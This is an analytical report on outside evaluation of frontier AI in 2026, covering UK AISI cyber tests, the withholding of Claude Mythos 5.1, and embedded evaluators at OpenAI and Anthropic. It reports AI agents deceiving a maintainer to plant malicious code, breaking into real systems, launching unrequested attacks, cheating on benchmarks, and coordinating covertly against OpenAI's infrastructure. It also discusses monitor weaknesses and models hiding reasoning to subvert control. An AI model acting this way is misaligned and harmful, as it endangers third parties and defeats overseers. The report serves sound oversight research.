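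An evaluator's token budget should be considered together with its testing window, because a short window can limit how many tokens the evaluator can use. If an evaluator ran AISI's 78 cyber tasks ten times each, the suite would use at most 1.95 billion tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per attempt, and at most 39 billion with a limit of 50 million. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. To finish the suite in three days of continuous testing, an evaluator would need the developer to serve up to about 7,500 tokens a second at the lower limit and 150,000 at the higher one. Before release, the developer controls how fast outsiders can use the model, so more funding alone does not solve the problem.

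Evaluators can use less compute by allocating it unevenly. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues tests whose results are still uncertain and stops those whose results are already precise. It is also trying to predict the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones. It now reports results at several budgets and is working to define the smallest budget beyond which a model gets no further. Without evidence of such a plateau, a developer who cites a failed test as proof of safety is assuming that more tokens would not have changed the result. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted the institute's warning to policymakers that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

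### When tests reached real systems

Good cyber tests can also be dangerous to run. From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests in which agents had internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, to see the models' full ability. eWeek reported that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and AISI identified no real-world harm.

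The result shows what can happen when an evaluator gets the access it needs, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behavior, because their versions have classifiers. The agents had no explicit rules for using the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI. In October, AISI published an investigation of the Mythos 5 agent's behavior and described how it had tightened security and what it still had to do.

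Other evaluators had similar trouble. A setup mistake in a test by Irregular, a security firm, let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. It described the halt in a late-August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI's runs with Mythos 5 began two days after the halt, so the halt evidently did not stop every outside cyber test of Anthropic's models.

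Stopping tests that may hurt strangers is sensible, but it also cuts off outside evidence on the abilities that caused the alarm. Under a voluntary system, the developer alone decides when testing restarts. Evaluators could have lost less evidence if they had been able to move quickly to a sealed simulation.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, in a fully simulated environment and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published the finding on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

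As with AISI's earlier tests for misbehavior, these rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what Astra would do on a real network, especially with its classifiers on.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved organisations only. The Financial Times soon reported that AISI had not received it before release, although some American bodies had. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before.

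Retellings of the newspaper's report differ on who those American bodies were. Jones calls them "US vetting organisations", which suggests testers. A Russian-language summary, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, describes them as organisations that had passed vetting, which suggests approved customers. A customer using a model to find flaws in its own software is not checking Anthropic's claims about risk.

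Anthropic gave little explanation for the decision. It announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". Bloomberg reported in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, published by Business Standard, that AISI received no explanation. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they could not confirm it at first.

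The British government publicly played the matter down. The Cabinet Office told ITPro, for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only the previous week. The government had declined to give a running commentary in January, but now named a model to show that its access was intact. Privately, a government source told the Financial Times that officials feared AISI would stop receiving the most advanced models. In August, the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to them would mean.

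Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This is a reasonable defence of AISI's overall coverage, but it does not help anyone judge Mythos 5.1.

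On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

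The official's account fits what happened with Mythos 5.1, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated that the US request had led Anthropic to withhold the model. Yet AISI had tested Astra before its release in the same week. The US request could still explain the withholding if US authorities had finished with Astra in time, or if Washington treated the two companies differently. Anthropic declined to comment, so the request remains a probable but unconfirmed cause.

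Even a policy of letting the US review models first and share them later would shorten AISI's already short testing windows. If US testers must finish before British testers start, and the release date stays the same, AISI loses as much time as the US review takes.

The White House reversed its position in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays The Telegraph's report that Narayan had lobbied for the change, which covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan announced it on 12 October. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). As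 of 26 October, AISI's blog listed no evaluation of Mythos 5.1.

### Should governments be able to demand a model?

A British legal power to compel testing would probably not have changed the outcome of the Mythos 5.1 case, though the case looks like a strong argument for such a power. Anthropic is an American company, it offered the model only to American organisations, and the US government seems to have wanted the model kept in the country. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily apply that condition to a model that nobody in Britain can buy.

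A law would do more for models that companies do want to sell there. It could set the length of the test, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards, all of which AISI now has to negotiate. It could also let AISI publish without worrying about losing access to later models. And it could cover models still in development. In October 2024 UK AISI wrote that a more sophisticated approach would test models at intervals over their whole life, for instance when one in training overtakes the best existing model. Companies have little reason to offer outsiders access at that stage unless required to.

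Supporters of the voluntary system can point out that three of the leading developers gave AISI unreleased models, and that AISI has been able to test with the cyber classifiers switched off, which a cautious legislator might not think to require. A company that is legally required to give access may hand over only what the law specifies and have a lawyer answer questions. It may also release its product later in Britain, a much smaller market than the US.

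As eWeek points out, any testing requirement would also have to define whether it covers the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and a network connection. It would need to specify a token budget too, since AISI's July results show that the same model can have a two-hour or a 14-hour time horizon depending on the budget. A token limit set in law in 2026 would probably be out of date within a year or two, so a regulator would need the power to revise it.

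Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, describes AISI's early access as patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government. She nevertheless wants Britain to rely on soft power. Her description seems accurate, but it shows the weakness of her remedy, because patrons can change their minds. Britain's best practical argument for access is AISI's expertise, because companies and the US government are more likely to share models with an institute that finds things they would otherwise miss.

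As of December 2026, neither the UK nor the US federal government is known to have given its institute the power to demand access to a model before release, though the EU has gone further.

| | Basis for government tests | Power to demand a model | Related measures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Voluntary agreements | None; in July Narayan did not rule out a law | Planned amendments on reporting AI-related security breaches; a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI |
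| US | Voluntary agreements | No general federal power | Temporary export limits on Anthropic's models; a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies |
| EU | The AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Enforcement powers since 2 August |

The British amendments would impose stricter breach-reporting duties on companies that run critical infrastructure. The government would learn more about attacks, but AISI would not get any more models to test.

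The US government can pressure developers to grant access that is nominally voluntary. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after finding a way around their safeguards, and ITPro reported that Anthropic offered the government expanded early access to get the restrictions lifted. Anthropic was not choosing freely, because it was negotiating under an export ban. But the government used its influence to control who could use the models, and it doesn't have to tell the public what its testers found.

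Under the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself if a company's information is insufficient or if the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and require access through an API or by other technical means, including to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice separately suggests 20 working days for outside evaluations that companies arrange themselves.

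The Act gives the Commission power to investigate, but it does not require a government test before every release. It applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so the Commission would probably have had little power over Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic supplied the model only to organisations in the United States.

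## July to November 2026: evaluators working inside the companies

The government institutes mostly tested models that companies sent them. Between July and November 2026, METR and several other organisations worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic, or agreed to, so that they could also read internal records and question staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and that an evaluator who receives only the model cannot examine those procedures and controls.

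METR had already spent three weeks with Anthropic's monitoring systems in March. Four more engagements followed, on quite different terms.

| Engagement | Outside staff | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face incident | 2 from METR, 1 from Redwood Research | 6 days in three visits, 29 July to 16 August | What the agents did, and why |
| OpenAI, monitoring pilot | 1 from METR, 1 from Redwood Research | 21 July to 11 August | How OpenAI monitors its own agents |
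| Anthropic, announced 15 October | 6 from METR | No end date reported | Risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices |
| OpenAI, announced 16 November | 6 from Apollo Research, plus METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

On 28 July METR published a list of questions that outsiders should answer after an AI system misbehaves. A day later it agreed with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the agreement and the findings.

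The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled ones on METR's list, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark the agents were working on had contributed to their behavior. That question suited OpenAI because the answer could place some of the cause outside the model, but it was fair. Many of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

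OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but both fell outside the investigation. It also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes. Three topics from METR's list were left out too: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. The evaluators could therefore explain the incident but had little basis for judging whether it would happen again.

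The evaluators originally had two days on site. For the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample contains mostly agents that attacked, and few that merely talked to the others or stayed out. The evaluators asked how OpenAI had built the datasets and recorded the datasets' gaps in their drafts. OpenAI invited them back, and on the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. They learned only then that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work, so a report written after the two planned days would have been wrong about who was in charge.

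Wijk and colleagues used the larger dataset to check whether OpenAI had given them nearly everything. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 can support that claim, since the 95% upper bound on the missing share would be about 3% if every message had been traceable. Outside evaluators have rarely been able to test a developer's disclosure like this. The check was still limited because OpenAI supplied both datasets and copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them delete messages. Wijk and colleagues thought deletion unlikely but could not rule it out.

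About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that the evaluators could not query. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it prevented the most informative experiments, such as rerunning an agent with clearer instructions to see whether it still joined the attack. The evaluators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could request additional datasets, which OpenAI provided several times. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

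The three evaluators could not read all the transcripts themselves, because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was only two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, which would take one person about 65 working years to read at 20,000 tokens an hour. The evaluators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 in free credits, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, the evaluator from Redwood Research, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

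The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case its summary failed to make clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive. The evaluators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one. Using another company's model would have avoided the conflict of interest, but it would have required OpenAI to share its transcripts with a competitor's system.

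OpenAI agreed at the outset to let the evaluators describe the scope and conditions of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the evaluators included marked paraphrases of others. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They published on 26 August, ten days after the last visit.

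The evaluators also changed some emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. As with METR's May report, the need for good relations with companies affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. This time the evaluators also knew that they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been blunter.

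### The monitoring pilot at OpenAI

While that investigation was under way, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI for a pilot review of its internal monitoring. The findings became public on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. The September paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the Hugging Face investigation as the second embedded assessment of a frontier developer and does not mention the pilot, which had started eight days before that investigation.

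The two researchers could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and speak to some of its technical staff, Reuters reported. They were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including its monitoring of agents.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received, by agreement, a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. A summary is a reasonable compromise, because a detailed account of a monitor's weaknesses could help an attacker, or a later model that reads it. But unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Security doesn't explain that restriction, because a statement that OpenAI had removed something important would not reveal what it was. METR and Redwood Research said they expected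 more transparency in future evaluations.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. They had also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was expanding it during the exercise. Evaluators given early model checkpoints had faced the same problem. By October, the public had a summary of the older system's faults and OpenAI's statement that it had fixed them. A short return visit could have tested the patches, but the evaluators had no reported right to make one.

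### METR's arrangement with Anthropic

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to host embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did the same, because such evaluators could verify that developers follow the safety practices they describe.

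METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic has an obvious reason for each exclusion, but each could limit what METR can conclude. Without customer data, METR can study how agents behave when Anthropic's staff use them but not how they behave for paying users. If lawyers run an inquiry into an incident, some of the most candid documents may become privileged.

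The exclusion of architecture may matter most, because METR's argument in May that agents could not plan a serious attack in secret depended partly on what companies had told it about their models' architecture. If Anthropic built a model that could reason at length without writing its reasoning down, the architecture would be some of the best evidence of that. METR can still test for this ability, but a low score may only mean that the tests failed to elicit it.

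METR's publication rights are the strongest it has reported for work on a single company. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined cases, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR had asked for terms like these in March.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

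| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much as in the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. A trial period is normal between organisations that have not worked together for long, but this one means that Anthropic will make that decision just after reading SecureBio's review, and can block the review's publication in the meantime.

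METR published a review of the August report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October, and one of the section on automated research on 5 November. The second review cast doubt on whether Anthropic's July models were still below the company's early warning threshold. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a METR report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's model development raised concern in the field, and some people called for regulation. So METR can publish findings that are unfavourable to Anthropic, and the ban on vetoes protects its conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

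### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and setting cooling-off periods for assessors.

The public knows more about Apollo's agreement than about any of the others. Apollo will investigate subversion, which it defines as a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the four areas Apollo will examine, and OpenAI's post, as quoted by thezvi, phrases them as claims to test. A finding in OpenAI's favor could be wrong in a different way for each claim.

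| Claim | Evidence open to Apollo | How a favorable finding could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | Relevant code and data; training records with rewards and reasoning | The incentive arose in a run outside the agreed ones |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Unreleased models and training checkpoints; OpenAI's results | The model recognised the tests |
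| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring systems and flagged behavior | The monitors missed an attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Reasoning from training and use | The model learned to leave such reasoning out |

A favorable finding on these claims would mean that the tests found nothing, so its strength depends on how thorough they were. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if models can plan subversion without any visible reasoning, the absence of flagged attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence. Apollo is right to test the two together. It plans to cover both in the second of its two public reports, after a first report on training incentives.

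OpenAI has considerable control over how widely Apollo can search. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Suppose the agreed periods include a quarter of a model's internal use and OpenAI's monitors flag 80% of attempts at subversion. The flags would then alert Apollo to about 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the attempts. If there were only one attempt, Apollo would probably miss it. Apollo may do better by searching the logs itself.

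OpenAI may withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible or a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavorable. Nearly all documents about how a company trains its best models contain intellectual property, so this promise will be hard to enforce unless Apollo can see OpenAI's reasons for each refusal.

#### What employees tell Apollo

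Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest others. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo has to send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

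The rule has a sound purpose, since an employee can misremember and a published rumor is hard to take back. It also allows awkward findings to be reported. For example, an employee might tell Apollo that a training run had rewarded a model for hiding errors. If Apollo found the run in the records, it could publish the finding. If the run was outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declined, readers would learn that Apollo had asked about something OpenAI would not confirm.

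The weakness is in the step before that. Employees who know their statements may end up in a request to OpenAI will assume managers can guess the source, especially when OpenAI chose the small group of employees who can speak.

#### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. A broader review of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope, so it is unclear whether METR will get to check the fixes from the summer.

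Transluce, a research lab, will judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training. According to thezvi, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a large gap, because evaluating such models is a major reason for working inside companies. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second phase of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results are used in release decisions.

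Goodfire, whose researchers study what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. thezvi writes that this seems a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Useful work for OpenAI's safety teams is welcome, but outsiders shouldn't count it as a check on them.

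### Altman's pledge

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Within a day of the November announcement, critics said the agreements fell short.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be able to talk to employees. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors could read staff messages on OpenAI's internal Slack.

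A rough calculation supports her. If one in 20 of the relevant staff knows about a problem, nine interviews with randomly chosen people, the number the Hugging Face investigators held, would have about a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of including at least one of them. A list that OpenAI draws up is not a random sample, so the chance could be higher or much lower. Investigators who can search Slack or hear from anyone who wants to talk do not have to guess whom to ask.

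thezvi raised a different objection: none of the four assessments asks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. He also published statements by three former OpenAI safety researchers who regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all, given what Altman had promised. Nobody had a good answer, he wrote. According to thezvi, OpenAI had dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He does not say whether that was justified, but he expects it to make other employees more reluctant to speak to assessors.

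The former researchers may have reasons to think badly of OpenAI, and Mother Jones, another critic, belongs to an organisation that is suing the company. But their main points don't depend on their motives, because the published terms show the limits on scope and staff.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's post as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and that the assessments support the company's commitments under the White House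 accord, a voluntary agreement that it and other companies signed in September.

These agreements plausibly meet the accord's call for independent assessments of safety controls, but they do not yet fulfil the pledge. OpenAI's own phrase, "some of the same", is weaker than Altman's claim. A month earlier, Anthropic had given METR access close to that of its own risk teams, so the absence of a standard can't fully explain the difference. OpenAI's terms are better in at least one respect, since Apollo can publish its own conclusions and describe the limits of its work, while SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish at all. Apollo called the pilot a first step towards broader rights.

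On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Apollo had no results by then, and its four months could not have ended before March 2027.

### What the proposals ask for

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and others produced in September, recommends that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. It recommends that developers also grant any other request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluators the reason. At a minimum, it recommends that assessments cover how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

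The paper recommends continuous assessments, because both models and safeguards change quickly, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Continuous assessment would have closed the gap left by the monitoring pilot, since an evaluator still on site could have tested the patches. The paper accepts regular reviews of flexible length as a stopgap. It also says evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter, keep editorial control over those reports, and include any recommendations the company has not yet acted on.

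The proposals about what happens after a finding appear less often in the actual agreements. Under them, a senior employee would be accountable for responding to the evaluators, and the company would publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body above management, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in the worst cases to a government. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds something alarming in an unreleased model may only be able to raise it privately with the people who built it or publish a report weeks later.

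METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. It deals with loss of control and has three parts: analysing a company's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, assessing whether internal agents could do serious harm without the company catching them, and measuring how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

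Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that, for a proper investigation of alignment, evaluators should "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" studying similar questions would have, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. An evaluator with that access could change one part of a training process and see whether the misbehavior disappears. With records alone, the evaluator has to infer the cause from what the company happened to save. OpenAI's November agreement gives METR checkpoints and records from one run, which is enough to look for bad behavior but probably not enough to explain its cause.

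### People, secrets and goodwill

METR took part in all four engagements. It has money for more, having reported in August about $71 million in new commitments over six months. People who can do this work may be harder to find. The drafters of the EU's code of practice had 5 to 15 companies in mind, which would need 30 to 90 full-time evaluators if each hosted a team of six. The Hugging Face investigation also took up nine OpenAI researchers' time during an emergency. AI agents can make up for some of the shortage, but then evaluators need a way to check the agents.

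Concentration also makes leaks a more serious concern, because METR now works inside two competitors. In August METR disclosed that someone had stolen a key for using public models and that attackers had later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. In the summer OpenAI kept its devices on the premises, which guards against most theft of files but can't stop an evaluator from remembering a useful idea. To reduce that risk, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests keeping evaluators physically apart from unrelated work and using contracts to delay their move to a competitor.

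Companies can use these precautions to shape an evaluation as well as protect it. OpenAI approves the members of many of the assessment teams, according to Mother Jones. Vetting for security is reasonable, but it also lets a company turn down an evaluator known for asking difficult questions, and outsiders would see only the team it accepted. Reuters reported that experts have raised the same concern about the choice of organisations, since Anthropic and OpenAI both decide who reviews them.

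*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that on-site inspection is ordinary in nuclear power, banking and meat production. US laws and regulations provide for those inspections, so a plant cannot end them over a report it dislikes. But an AI company can decline to renew its agreement with an evaluator, and METR's spring pilot let companies leave without public notice.

In late 2026 most of the assessors also stood to gain something more from the company they were assessing. Transluce had a statement of intent for a longer project, METR had an unfinished agreement on monitoring, Apollo wanted broader access and SecureBio was waiting to hear about a higher tier. This can matter even if no evaluator softens a finding, because the company can offer the next project to whichever evaluator it found easiest to work with. A company could remove much of that pressure by signing the terms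 of the follow-up before it sees the first report.
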